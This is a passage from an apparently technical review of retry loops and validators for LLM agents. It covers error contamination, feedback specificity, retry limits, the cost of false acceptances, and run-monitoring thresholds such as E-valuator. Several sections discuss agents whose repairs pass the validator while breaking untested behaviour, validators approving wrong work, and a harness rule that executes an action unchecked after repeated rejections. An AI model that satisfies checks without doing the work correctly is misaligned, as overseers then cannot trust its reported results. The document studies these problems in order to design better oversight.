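The clean retries succeeded half as often as first attempts, although no failed attempt was in their context. Selection alone therefore caused a large drop of the kind that contamination explains in Yang's model. The failures also differed greatly in how hard they were to fix. Of the 181, 63 were not fixed under any of the five conditions, while 17 were fixed under all five.

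The estimated effect of showing the agent its transcript was a gain of 9.4 percentage points in success (95% interval −0.5 to +18.9), which rules out more than a slight harm in this setting. A replication with the larger gpt-5.4 gave a similar but less certain gain of 10.6 points (−8.9 to +29.3). However, the harness had shortened the transcript and restored the files, so these results do not rule out harm from continuing in a long, unedited conversation.

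None of the four kinds of memory was significantly better than a clean retry. After the first 46 bugs, the transcript seemed to raise success by 18.6 points, but on the remaining 29 it lowered success by 5.9 points, so a smaller study could easily have misled. The lesson that the model wrote from the transcript had no measurable advantage over the transcript itself, although it required an extra model call.

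The transcript may have helped by making the agent less likely to give up. Without the transcript, 31% of retries changed no source files, compared with 14% when it was included. In a follow-up test, merely telling the agent that its last attempt had failed had no significant effect. Retries with the transcript fixed 12.2 percentage points more of gpt-5.4-mini's failures than retries with that notice.

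Test results in the context may also make a retry more likely to break other tests. Among successful retries, 11 of 71 with the transcript did so, compared with 3 of 54 clean retries and 3 of 67 with the lesson. As with Ornith's repairs, the risk is that the agent fixes what the validator tests but breaks what it doesn't test.

### Where contamination does occur

Past errors can make new ones more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) with a task of constant difficulty. In each turn, the model looked up the value of a word in a list and added it to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with prepared ones and varied the share that were wrong. The more errors this history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, even for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. But the accuracy of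 Qwen3 models that reason before answering stayed stable, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

The experiment used turns within one long task rather than retries, but it isolates the effect that Yang assumes. The results suggest that the effect depends strongly on the model and that agents built on reasoning models may largely avoid it.

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measures the effect in single tool calls. Six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, chose among four possible calls. On average, the probability of a particular wrong call rose from 6% before the model had tried it to 54% once the call and its error message were in the context. With a neutral result in place of the error message, 83% of the increase remained, so most of it came from having the call's text in the context. Larger models of the same family were less affected.

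Gumaan found that an instruction not to repeat failed calls did not help, but replacing a failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. JevAct's temporary feedback follows a similar principle.

When their context was cleared completely, Gumaan's agents often repeated their mistake, because they saw the original prompt again and always chose the most probable output. They repeated failed calls 2.6 times as often as agents that kept the ordinary transcript. Redraw therefore needs some randomness in the model's output or a change to the prompt.

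### How specific must the feedback be?

A diagnosis helps most when it narrows what the agent should do next. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, varied the feedback in 50 short text-adventure games. The model had up to four tries to write a plan of at most four commands, and a program checked each plan. Every version of the feedback included the rejected plan.

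| Feedback after an invalid command | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The original error message | 28% | 16% |
| The position and text of the invalid command | 36% | 18% |
| The same, plus valid commands, in prose | 70% | 58% |
| The same, plus valid commands, as JSON | 72% | 58% |

Pointing out the mistake helped little, but listing up to 12 commands the game would accept raised success by about 40 points. The format made almost no difference. Some validators can provide such a list, such as a database that returns a customer's existing order numbers, but many can't. For example, a test suite can't list the programs that would pass it.

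*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested feedback on answers that had to satisfy a list of requirements. Five models answered 30 tasks requiring specialist knowledge, and the researchers measured the share of initially failed requirements that a later attempt met.

| Retry | Failed requirements later met |
|---|---|
| Independent new attempts | 36.5% |
| Earlier answers and the verdict "failed" | 34.4% |
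| A critique by a model that had not seen the requirements | 36.8% |
| A critique by a model that had seen the requirements | 73.8% |

A general critique was no better than starting again, but a critique based on the actual requirements doubled the repair rate. The second critic had the grading criteria, so this comparison shows the value of knowing them, not of critique itself. A team that can write down its requirements can give them to its validator, but it could also give many of them to the agent at the start.

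A rejection without an explanation helps some agents more than others. On two sets of coding problems, pass-or-fail feedback raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate within five attempts by 17–26 points compared with independent attempts. The same feedback changed the results of DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash by at most 3.3 points. Across the study's coding runs, 48% of Qwen's revisions were exact copies of the failed attempt, while Sonnet never submitted a copy.

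Even an agent that follows the feedback can fail. Yen and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to label 842 revisions. It labeled 44% as addressing all of the feedback, 34% as addressing some and 22% as addressing none. Many revisions that addressed everything still failed because they broke a requirement the previous version had met. A validator should therefore recheck all the requirements after a repair, not just the ones that failed.

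Summaries of earlier attempts can be poor substitutes for the attempts themselves. When Yen and colleagues replaced the attempts with a summary, success changed by less than two points on coding and instruction-following tasks but fell by 14.4 points on medical questions. In *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), agents wrote 24 summaries of failed attempts at a visual puzzle. The agents blamed the execution or missing observations in all 24, recommended continuing with the failed plan in 15, and never proposed a different plan.

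### Does the feedback have to match the failure?

A retry with feedback may succeed because the feedback contains generally useful advice. Aphale and Singh (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, using a small model that wrote programs for a simulated robot arm. They took 252 failed programs for lifting and stacking cubes, reset the scene, and allowed up to five retries.

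| What the retry received | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| The original task only | 68.3% |
| Advice chosen for the failure that had occurred | 85.3% |
| Advice chosen for a different failure | 86.1% |
| One fixed piece of advice for each task | 86.1% |
| The failed program and matching advice, with a request to edit it | 21.4% |

Advice written for a different failure worked as well as advice that matched the actual one. The mismatched advice still concerned the same task, such as a reminder to grasp a cube at its center, so it could have been in the prompt from the start. On 700 new scenes, including such advice in the initial prompt raised first-attempt success from 19.3% to 36.9%, though other wording changed as well. A study that compares repair only with a plain redraw may therefore attribute a gain to the diagnosis that better instructions would have produced without any rejection.

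Advice that does not fit the task can do harm. In another task, the robot had to pick up a nut by its rim, but the standard advice after a failed grasp was to aim for the center. Retries with advice recovered 82.5% of the failures, compared with 97.5% for redraws without advice.

The very low result for editing the failed program is harder to interpret, because both the instruction to the model and the material it saw changed. The result is still a reason to test repair against starting again before adopting repair.

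Starting again sometimes works less well than repairing with feedback. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), a language model wrote lists of rules that had to work across many situations. On randomly generated grids, the share of test cases covered by verified rules was about 14 percentage points higher with validator feedback than with independent restarts. On more regular groups of cases, the difference was much smaller. This may be because a complicated set of rules is hard to get right in a single draft, so a later attempt gains more from building on an earlier one.

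### Going back only as far as the mistake

An agent often gets many steps right before it makes a mistake. A full restart repeats those steps and may get them wrong. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, reran each of 54 successful runs by teams of web agents three times, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed. So if a validator rejects a correct result, a full restart can easily replace it with a wrong one.

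Luan and colleagues also compared ways of rescuing 536 failed runs. Restarting from scratch up to three times rescued 6.9%. Adding the agents' own reflection on the failed answer rescued 4.3%, and adding a separate model's critique rescued 3.7%, so general feedback again did not help.

Their alternative was to return to the step where something first looked wrong. A set of rules and a model judge checked for symptoms such as repeated actions or an unresolved error. The harness then replayed the recorded steps up to that point, gave the agents an instruction about the problem, and let them continue. One such intervention rescued 20.1% of the runs, compared with 3.7% when the harness intervened at a random step.

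The method intervened at a better place and with a more specific instruction, and the experiment does not separate the effects of the two. The experiment measured rescues only in runs known to have failed, so it does not show how often the judge would interrupt a run that was going well. Replay also requires the harness to restore or isolate anything the agents have changed outside their context.

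When replay is impractical, a harness can restart cleanly but keep a record of the failure. The evidence favors this over leaving the whole failed attempt in the context, particularly for small models, provided the record is specific. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a harness that resets the context and files after each rejection and gives the next attempt a list of past failures. For each failure, the list includes the first unmet criterion, the validator's full feedback on it, and any criteria the agent had met earlier but then broken.

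## How many retries should be allowed, and what happens when they run out?

Both repair and redraw need a retry limit, because some tasks are beyond the agent and some validators will never accept a correct result. In the studies that measured performance against the number of attempts, most of the gain came within the first five attempts, and performance sometimes fell after that. The harness also needs a rule for handling work that the validator still rejects after the last attempt.

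### Enterprise search with up to 20 attempts

*Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (Choubey, Peng et al., 2025) describes a simulated software company with 530 employees and 39,190 chat messages, documents, meeting transcripts and other records. A ReAct agent running on GPT-4o searched these records to answer questions such as which customer had the most unresolved bugs. The records contain the answers to 815 of the questions but not to another 699, for which the agent should recognize that the information is missing.

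Each attempt was a complete ReAct run. A model judge decided whether the run had produced a valid answer, and the first approval ended the loop. If no attempt passed, the harness fell back on a simpler system that searched once and answered from what it found.

| Attempts allowed | Average score, answerable questions (out of 100) | Unanswerable questions recognized |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.96 | 23.0% (161 of 699) |
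| 5 | 36.74 | 20.6% (144 of 699) |
| 10 | 37.14 | 20.0% (140 of 699) |
| 20 | 37.29 | 19.2% (134 of 699) |

Five attempts produced 87% of the gain from 20, and the last ten added only 0.15 points. On questions about content, such as a product's weaknesses, the score fell from 34.4 to 33.2 between 10 and 20 attempts, though a difference of that size may be due to chance.

In the paper's main results, the measure in the last column is the share of unanswerable questions that a system correctly recognized, and the percentages correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 699. On that reading, the agent recognized 27 fewer unanswerable questions when allowed 20 attempts instead of one. The appendix, however, calls the column the share of unanswered questions, which would make its fall an improvement. Choubey and colleagues warn that more attempts increase the risk of invented answers.

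The judge's task probably explains both trends. The judge looked for a valid answer, so a run that found nothing was likely to fail, even when finding nothing was the right result. The harness then gave the agent another chance to find something that looked like an answer. A confident wrong answer could pass on the first try, so the retries would mainly have helped runs that gave no answer.

Retries also did little to fix the agent's main weakness, finding the evidence. GPT-4o scored 61.7 when it received the relevant records directly, compared with 37.3 when it had 20 attempts. In a sample of 50 runs, the agent tended to rely on the first search result instead of looking further, and it is likely to do the same on a retry.

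### Laboratory protocols with up to three attempts

A validator can still approve bad work when the retry limit is low. *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns written laboratory instructions into robot commands. A model called the parser puts the instructions into a fixed structure, and ordinary code expands them into commands. A model judge then compares the commands with the original text. If the judge rejects them, the parser receives a list of errors and suggested corrections. After three rejected attempts, the harness records a final failure.

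The study ran every combination of seven parsers and three validators on 30 protocols for ELISA, a common test for measuring proteins. With GPT-5 or Llama 4 Maverick as the validator, almost every protocol either passed on the first attempt or failed all three attempts. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, many protocols passed on the second or third attempt.

Choi and colleagues attribute the difference to the leniency of GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 passed only about 5–60% of the smaller parsers' protocols on the first attempt and hardly any of the rest on later attempts. Its feedback rarely led to a version it would approve. The harness used the same random seed for every attempt at a protocol, so only the feedback could make a retry produce anything different.

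Experts had prepared a reference translation of each protocol. The accuracy score below, which runs from 0 to 1, counts the parameters and commands that match the reference and deducts points for extra ones.

| Parser (validator: Claude Sonnet 4.6) | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy by the third attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.998 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.931 | about 0.95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick | about 0.4 | 0.7–0.8 |
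| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2 | 0.35–0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.069 | about 0.13 |

Accuracy rose sharply after the first attempt and then levelled off, so a higher limit would probably have added little.

The paper reports how many protocols passed but not how many of the passes were correct. For GPT-4.1-nano, the weakest parser, the published figures imply an upper bound on the average accuracy of approved translations. About 40% of its protocols (roughly 12 of 30) eventually passed, and its average accuracy was about 0.13. Even if every rejected translation scored zero, the approved ones averaged at most 0.13/0.40, or about 0.33.

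Very few of this parser's protocols passed on the first attempt, so most of those approvals came from retries. A team that watched only the pass rate would see the loop recover a third or more of the protocols, but most of the recovered ones must have contained serious errors, and this system sends approved command sequences to the robot.

### Answers gained and lost in each round

A retry can also replace a correct answer that the validator wrongly rejected. Wan, Fang and colleagues tracked this effect in web research agents in *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (2026). Their validator looks for suspicious steps in the agent's record and writes up to three specific questions, such as whether a source really contains a claim. Another agent searches the web to answer them, and a model judge scores the original answer from 1 to 4. A score of 3 or 4 ends the loop.

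This validator's reported rates are consistent with a test on 90 answers in which it rejected 30 of 42 wrong answers (71%) and 10 of 48 correct ones (21%). On those counts, a quarter of its rejections sent the agent away from a correct answer.

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the agent's model, accuracy on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, rose from about 52% to a peak of 60.1% after four rounds of feedback, then fell to about 59% after ten. The table shows results for two other sets of difficult search questions. Round 0 is the answer before any feedback.

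| Feedback rounds | XBench-DeepSearch | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 5% |
| 1 | 42% | 8% |
| 2 | 47% | 10% |
| 3 | 41% | 10% |
| 4 | 45% | 9% |
| 6 | 43% | 9% |
| 8 | 42% | 9% |
| 10 | 44% | 9% |

Wan and colleagues report that changes from wrong to right were more common at first but soon became rare, while changes from right to wrong were less common but continued in later rounds. This is expected when tasks differ in difficulty. The agent quickly fixes the mistakes it can, but each time the validator rejects a correct answer, the agent has another chance to abandon it.

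The peaks overstate what a team could gain by choosing the right limit, because the team has to set the limit before it knows which round will be best. On XBench-DeepSearch, the gain was 6 points at the best round but 3 after all ten. Accuracy there also rose by 5 points in one round and fell by 6 in the next, so some of the movement is probably noise. The feedback could also include the correct answer if the validator had found it, so part of the gain may come from the validator's own research.

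*Reasoning Jury* (2026) gives exact counts for a single retry. A panel of models examined written solutions to reasoning problems and flagged 877 as defective, but 505 of these had reached the correct answer.

| Feedback for the retry | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers lost | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markers on the suspect steps | 146 of 372 (39.2%) | 27 of 505 (5.3%) | 71.2% |
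| Fuller feedback | 181 of 372 (48.7%) | 18 of 505 (3.6%) | 76.2% |

Before the retry, 57.6% of the flagged answers were correct. Retrying still improved accuracy, because the model seldom abandoned a correct answer and corrected almost half of the wrong ones. With the fuller feedback, it corrected ten wrong answers for each correct one it lost. The experiment did not test retrying without feedback, so a second attempt alone might account for part of the improvement. The effect of a third or fourth attempt can't be predicted from these counts, since the easily corrected answers would already have been fixed.

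### The best limit when a wrong answer has a cost

Accuracy counts a wrong answer and no answer as equally bad. In practice, a faulty program that passes its tests can do more damage than no program. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) therefore subtracts a penalty for every wrong program that passes the validator.

The researchers generated 200 programs for each problem in HumanEval. They used the benchmark's original tests as the validator and a much larger set as ground truth. A correct program that passed the validator earned 1 point, a wrong one that passed lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, and a problem without a passing program scored 0. The researchers put the programs in random order 1,000 times and calculated the average score for every limit from 1 to 200 attempts. They did not deduct points for computing time.

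When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main comparison (from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families). When the penalty was high enough, the best limit was zero, meaning the model should not have attempted the problems at all.

The success formula given earlier explains why a limit of zero is possible. Let *c* be the cost of a wrong result, measured against a value of 1 for a correct one. With *s* again the chance that the validator approves an attempt, and with equally hard tasks, the expected value of allowing *N* attempts is

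```
value = (1 − (1 − s)^N) × [precision − c × (1 − precision)]
```

The number of attempts appears only in the first factor, which always grows with *N*. The sign depends on the second factor, which is positive only if

```
precision > c / (1 + c)
```

If tasks were equally hard and attempts used no resources, the best limit would therefore be either zero or infinity. For example, if accepting a wrong answer did four times as much harm as accepting a right one did good, unlimited retries would be best when more than 80% of the validator's approvals were correct, and no retries would be best when fewer were.

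A limit such as three or five makes sense because tasks vary in difficulty. Stroebl and colleagues found that most HumanEval problems were either very easy or very hard for a given model. The easy ones left the loop early, as in the retail example with mixed difficulty, so the share of approved programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts.

In the retail example, precision fell from 58% at the first attempt to 39% and then 26%, which implies a finite limit on retries. The table shows the loop's value per 100 tasks.

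| Cost of a wrong result | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts | Best limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.2 | 41.7 | 44.2 | None |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 23.4 | 22.2 | 2 attempts |
| 1 | 9.6 | 5.1 | 0.3 | 1 attempt |
| 2 | −13.9 | −31.5 | −43.7 | 0 attempts |

A team can set its own limit by labeling a sample of approved results as right or wrong, grouping them by the attempt at which they passed, and stopping before the first attempt whose precision is below *c*/(1 + *c*). When *c* is 0.5, this threshold is 33%, and in the example the second attempt meets it but the third does not. Approvals from a proof checker such as Lean are almost always right, so they meet the threshold at any realistic value of *c*, and only time and money limit the number of attempts.

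The best limit varied widely between models. The share of wrong programs rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B, but slowly for the Code Llama models and Cohere's Command models. These models could use many more attempts, especially when wrong answers did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference. The experiment used short Python problems and models that are now old, so its finding that the best limit depends on how much harm errors do is more useful today than the figure of five.

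The calculation assumes that a task without an approved result is worth nothing. If a person can take over such tasks, ending the loop has a value of its own. With *v* for that value, the threshold becomes

```
precision > (c + v) / (1 + c)
```

The right number of retries depends on what the harness does when they run out. Suppose a wrong result does as much harm as a correct one does good, and handing the task to a person preserves 40% of its value. Accepting approved results is then better than handing off only if their precision exceeds 70%, compared with 50% if handing off had no value. Even the retail judge's first approvals have a precision of only 58%, so the shop would do better to send every case to its staff.

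### What to do with rejected work

The systems in these studies handle the end of the loop in different ways.

| At the limit, the harness | Example | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| reports failure | Laboratory protocols (Choi and colleagues) | No result |
| switches to a simpler system | Enterprise search (Choubey and colleagues) | An answer that no validator has approved |
| keeps the last attempt | Web research (Wan and colleagues) | An answer that the validator has rejected |
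| executes the next proposal unchecked | JevAct (*Think Before You Act*) | An action that may break the policy |

The example in the third row follows from how the study measured accuracy. It scored an answer for every question, even if the validator had not approved one by the last round.

Whether to release rejected work depends on how much of it is correct. This share follows from the same quantities as the precision of approval:

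```
share of rejected work that is correct = (1 − t) × p / (1 − s)
```

Here *p* is the base success rate and *t* is the share of correct work that the validator approves. This share varies widely among the validators described so far.

| Validator | Rejected | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|
| JevAct's questions about airline write calls | 34 | 2 (6%) |
| Model judge in retail service | 99 | 16 (16%) |
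| Validator for web research | 40 | 10 (25%) |
| Panel of models in *Reasoning Jury* | 877 | 505 (58%) |
| Program checks for web services, after retries | 17 | 13 (76%) |

A harness that discarded everything the last two validators rejected would throw away mostly good work. In those cases, it would make sense to deliver the result with a warning or have a person check both the work and the validator. A validator that rejects everything, as many of the generated program checks did, would look the same.

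With the retail judge, delivering the last rejected draft when retries run out would be a mistake, because it would be some of the worst work the harness has produced. Only 16% of the runs the judge rejected were correct, and that share shrinks as the easy tasks leave the loop. In the example with mixed difficulty, about 5% of the attempts rejected in the third round would be correct.

JevAct's rule is the hardest to defend on these figures. Its questions seldom reject a correct call, so repeated rejections are a strong sign that something is wrong, and some write calls are hard to undo. The rule does keep a mistaken validator from blocking a customer's legitimate request forever, and the agent may have fixed the call in response to the feedback. For a cancellation or a payment, though, asking a person would also prevent such a block, with less risk.

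### VReAct and stopping with a reason

A failure report is more useful if it identifies what failed. VReAct, Afoud and Wu's design, ends in either an answer that the validators accepted or an abstention that identifies the level at which the work failed. The levels come from software engineering, where separate tests cover the requirements, how the parts fit together, and each individual part. Each level has its own limit on rejections. Program checks run first, and a model judge evaluates only outputs that pass them.

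In September 2026, Afoud and Wu published a pilot of part of this design. Their agent used a small Llama 3.1 model, with 8 billion parameters, to answer questions that require linking facts from four Wikipedia paragraphs. One question asked for the son of a navigator who had explored the coast of the continent where a certain person was born.

| Version | Runs | Correct | No answer | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
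| Plain ReAct | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| ReAct with a planner | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Program checks, no planner | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Program checks and a planner | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Program checks, a planner and model judges | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The versions without checks never submitted an answer. Runs capped at 12 steps all reached the cap, and uncapped runs all repeated the same tool call until the model's provider refused further requests. The version with program checks and no planner answered correctly in eight runs and abstained in two.

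The ten runs cover only five questions, each asked twice. For the version with program checks and no planner, the second pass repeated the first exactly, so its eight correct runs out of ten represent four of the five questions. Afoud and Wu report the same for the version with a planner, but this cannot be right, because an exact repeat would produce an even number of correct runs and the table shows one correct run.

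The pilot also cannot show that the checks caused the improvement. The versions with checks had additional loop controls, one of which blocked the same tool call from running twice. Afoud and Wu acknowledge that this control alone could have prevented the endless repetition, and they plan to test the two separately.

In the pilot, program checks produced eight corrections from 24 rejections, and model judges produced one from three. A "correction" here means that the validator rejected an answer and then accepted a different one, whether or not the new answer was right. No version gave a wrong final answer, so the pilot did not test how well the checks catch wrong answers. In informal trials with larger models, the plain agents did finish, sometimes with confident wrong answers. Some of these passed every program check, and only the model judge rejected them.

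A fixed number of retries can be wasteful, as one part of the pilot shows. A model judge reviewed each plan before the agent carried it out and rejected all five, usually because the plan did not guarantee that two things mentioned in the question were the same. No plan can guarantee what a search will find, so no rewrite could have met that objection. When the retries ran out, the harness dropped the plan and gave the agent the whole question as a single task, and the agent answered four of the five correctly. The fallback did better than planning across all versions with checks, where 12 of the 15 runs without a plan succeeded, compared with 1 of the 12 runs that carried one out.

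A harness could detect such a dead end before reaching the limit. Afoud and Wu propose, but have not yet built, a record of rejections sorted by component and cause, so that two rejections of the same component for the same cause can end the loop. A simpler version would compare each new attempt with the previous one and stop if they are identical. This would have caught almost half of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions in the coding tests described earlier.

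The same record would help a person who takes over. In Afoud and Wu's software repair example, the agent stops with a message that its second edit failed because the patch could not be applied, and it keeps the edits that had passed. In customer service, the handover should also list any refund or cancellation the agent has already made, so the employee does not repeat it.

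## When is a validator worth its cost?

A validator costs something on every run but helps only when it stops a wrong result. To weigh one against the other, Zhang and colleagues calculate the net value per run of adding a component to a plain agent:

```
net value = V × (change in success rate)
          + L × (wrong acceptances avoided)
          − (added cost)
```

*V* is the value of a correct result and *L* is the loss when the harness accepts a wrong one, both in dollars. "Wrong acceptances avoided" is the drop in the share of all runs that are wrong but accepted. This differs from the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong runs that are accepted.

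### The break-even loss

Setting the net value to zero and solving for *L* gives the smallest loss at which the component pays for itself:

```
break-even L = (added cost − V × change in success rate) / wrong acceptances avoided
```

On the 15 of 16 retail tasks that change customer records, a final check by a model judge reduced wrong acceptances by 48.4 percentage points and added $0.0079 to the cost of each run. The success rate was also 6.6 points higher than without the validator, but the check can't have caused that because it runs after the work is over. With the success-rate term set to zero, the formula gives a break-even loss of 0.0079 / 0.4838, so the check is worth its cost if accepting a wrong result does more than about $0.016 of damage. If the damage is $2, the net value is 0.4838 × $2 − $0.0079, or $0.96 per run.

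The table compares the validator with a plan written in advance for each task, and with a full harness that combines the plan, the validator, memory, repair and rules for using tools. The last two columns are averages over *V* = $1, $5 and $20.

| Added to the plain agent | Change in success | Wrong acceptances avoided | Added cost per run | Net value, *L* = $2 | Net value, *L* = $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
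| Written plan | +19.0 points | 16.8 points | $0.004 | $1.97 | $35.13 |
| Validator | +6.6 points | 48.4 points | $0.008 | $1.53 | $97.31 |
| Full harness | −4.1 points | 49.8 points | $0.095 | $0.55 | $99.20 |

The validator alone avoided nearly as many wrong acceptances as the full harness, at a twelfth of the added cost. The full harness is slightly ahead at *L* = $200, but only because of a 1.4-point difference between two separate samples of runs.

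The 48.4-point reduction is also an average that weights all six models equally. Over all tasks, the reduction was 100 points for Claude Haiku, based on only ten pairs of runs, and 6 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the two strongest agents. The validator is therefore worth far less for an agent like DeepSeek V4 Pro than it appears from the table.

### When planning is worth more than checking

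A plan can turn a failed run into a correct one, whereas a final check without retries can only withhold the failure. Planning is therefore worth more when correct results are valuable and wrong ones do little harm. Using the figures in the table, with the validator's success term again set to zero, the plan has the higher net value when

```
0.190 × V + 0.168 × L − 0.004  >  0.484 × L − 0.008
```

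which simplifies to roughly *L* < 0.6 × *V*. If a correct result is worth $5, planning wins as long as a wrong one costs less than about $3.

That crossover probably overstates the value of planning. In a second retail experiment with 265 matched pairs of runs, Zhang and colleagues compared the plans with shuffled words from the store's policy, cut to the same length. The real plans raised success by only 7.2 points more than the shuffled words did (90% interval 1.2 to 13.4). With a gain of 7.2 points and everything else unchanged, the crossover would fall to about 0.2 × *V*.

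The gain was 13 points on the more complex tasks and 2 points on the simpler ones. It also varied by model, from about 13 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen-Turbo to slightly below zero for Kimi. When the models wrote their own plans, only Qwen-Turbo clearly benefited. The hand-written plans must therefore have contained something that most of the models' own plans lacked. The formula does not count the work of writing them by hand.

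A team can use both a plan and a validator. The study did not test the two together without the other components, so it does not show how much of each gain would remain when they are combined.

### The cost of withholding correct work

The formula counts a correct run as a success even if the validator rejects it and withholds it from the customer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a full accounting would have to include the costs of these rejections, human review, and maintenance.

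It is easy to add. Let *W* be the loss when the validator withholds a correct result. This is the result's full value if nobody follows up, and less if a retry or a person can recover it. The value of the check is then

```
L × (wrong runs stopped) − W × (correct runs withheld) − (added cost)
```

Of the 229 retail runs with the validator, it stopped 83 wrong ones (36.2%) and withheld 16 correct ones (7.0%). If withholding a correct result loses $5, the break-even *L* is (5 × 0.070 + 0.008) / 0.362, or about $0.99. If it loses nothing, the break-even *L* is $0.02.

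The correction can change the conclusion. The study reports that every component covers its added cost even at *L* = $2, the lowest loss it considered. But if a correct result is worth $20 and the shop loses the full $20 when the validator withholds it, the validator costs the shop $0.68 per run at *L* = $2, and its break-even loss is $3.88.

### How strict should the validator be?

A stricter validator stops more wrong results and withholds more correct ones. If it gives a score, the designer can choose the balance by setting the score required for approval. Suppose a result has probability *q* of being correct and a rejected result is worth nothing. Approving it gains *q* × *V* on average and loses (1 − *q*) × *L*, so the validator should approve only if

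```
q > L / (V + L)
```

This is the precision threshold from the previous section, applied to each result separately. If a correct result is worth $5 and a wrong one costs $2, the validator should approve any result with at least a 29% chance of being correct. If a wrong result costs $200, it should require at least a 98% chance.

A validator should be stricter when the agent can retry, because a rejection then gives the agent another chance at a good result. Iyengar tested this on SWE-Bench Verified, using a small labelled sample to choose the threshold for each number of attempts. This method used no validator for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. On issues outside the sample, its solve rate was 0.3 percentage points below that of the best choice in hindsight, compared with 2.6 points below for a fixed threshold of 0.5. The experiment treated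 a wrong patch as no worse than a missing one. If wrong patches do damage, some filtering can be worthwhile even with a single attempt.

The rule also assumes that the scores are calibrated, meaning that 30% of the results with a score of 0.3 are correct. *E-valuator* shows with an example that even calibrated scores don't limit false rejections. Of 100,000 runs, 99,000 score 0.005 and 1,000 score 0.5. If the scores are calibrated, 495 runs in the first group and 500 in the second succeed. A team that rejects every run with a score below 0.01, hoping to lose at most 1% of its successful runs, loses 495 of 995, or about half.

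### E-valuator: a limit on false rejections

*E-valuator* (first released in December 2025), which an earlier section introduced, lets a team set that limit directly, for the run as a whole rather than for each step. It works with any validator that scores a run after each step, and it flags a run as soon as the scores point strongly enough to failure. The harness can then stop the run. The method has four steps:

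1. The team collects runs with known outcomes, records the validator's scores and divides the runs into two sets.
2. On the first set, it trains a simple classifier for each step. The classifier estimates *g*, the chance that a run will succeed given its scores so far.
3. On the second set, it calculates a failure ratio *M* at every step of each successful run, notes the highest value in each run, and uses these maxima to choose a threshold.
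4. In use, the harness flags a new run the first time its *M* exceeds the threshold.

The ratio compares how likely the scores so far would be in a failing run and in a successful one:

```
M = (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π)
```

Here π is the share of all runs that succeed. If 60% of runs succeed and the scores so far give a run a 20% chance of success, *M* is 4 × 1.5 = 6, so these scores are six times as likely in a failing run as in a successful one. If the ratio were exact, no other statistic of its kind would grow faster on average in a failing run, measured on a logarithmic scale.

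With *n* successful runs in the second set, the threshold is the *k*-th smallest maximum, where *k* is the smallest number for which

```
P( Binomial(n, 1 − α) ≥ k ) ≤ δ
```

With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting threshold flags at most a share α of future successful runs. The overall false rejection rate is therefore at most α + δ. If there are too few successful runs, no *k* meets the condition and the method never flags anything. With the paper's settings, the second set needs at least 49 successful runs for an overall limit of 10%, and at least 116 for 5%.

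The guarantee assumes that the labelled runs and future runs are independent and come from the same distribution, so it no longer holds if the agent, the validator or the mix of tasks changes. It also does not limit false acceptance, so a useless validator can meet the limit by flagging almost nothing. A team that cares more about false acceptance can reverse the test to limit that instead.

The method kept false rejections within the chosen limit on all six sets of mathematics and knowledge questions tested. A shortcut that assumes the estimated ratio is exact, and so needs no labelled runs to set the threshold, exceeded the limit on four of them.

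In the HotpotQA test mentioned earlier, the method flagged 78% of failed runs and 31% of successful ones. Applying the same threshold procedure to the validator's raw scores flagged 36% of failed runs and 12% of successful ones. Not being flagged therefore multiplied the odds that a run was successful by 3.1 with the full method, compared with 1.4 with the raw scores.

Stopping runs early saves computing time but loses correct answers. On MATH, one setting used 84% of the original tokens (the units of text that models process) and kept 86% of the original accuracy, which fell from 57% to 49%. This roughly even trade makes sense if tokens are expensive or if the saved tokens are used for new attempts, but the paper leaves such retries to future work.

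### The Verifier Tax

Checking every action takes more compute than checking once at the end. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, with two small open models. It compared an agent that acted directly with a version in which the same model also planned each turn and checked each proposed action against the company's policy. After three rejections in a row, the harness executed the last proposal anyway.

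A run counted as a safe success if it completed the task without breaking a rule, for example by changing an order before verifying the customer's identity. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the plain agent and the second is for the agent with planning and policy checks.

| Agent and domain | Success | Safe success | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 23.3% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 2.8 times as many |
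| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% / 21.5% | 0.0% / 0.6% | 2.6 times as many |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 25.3% | 0.7% / 4.7% | 2.2 times as many |
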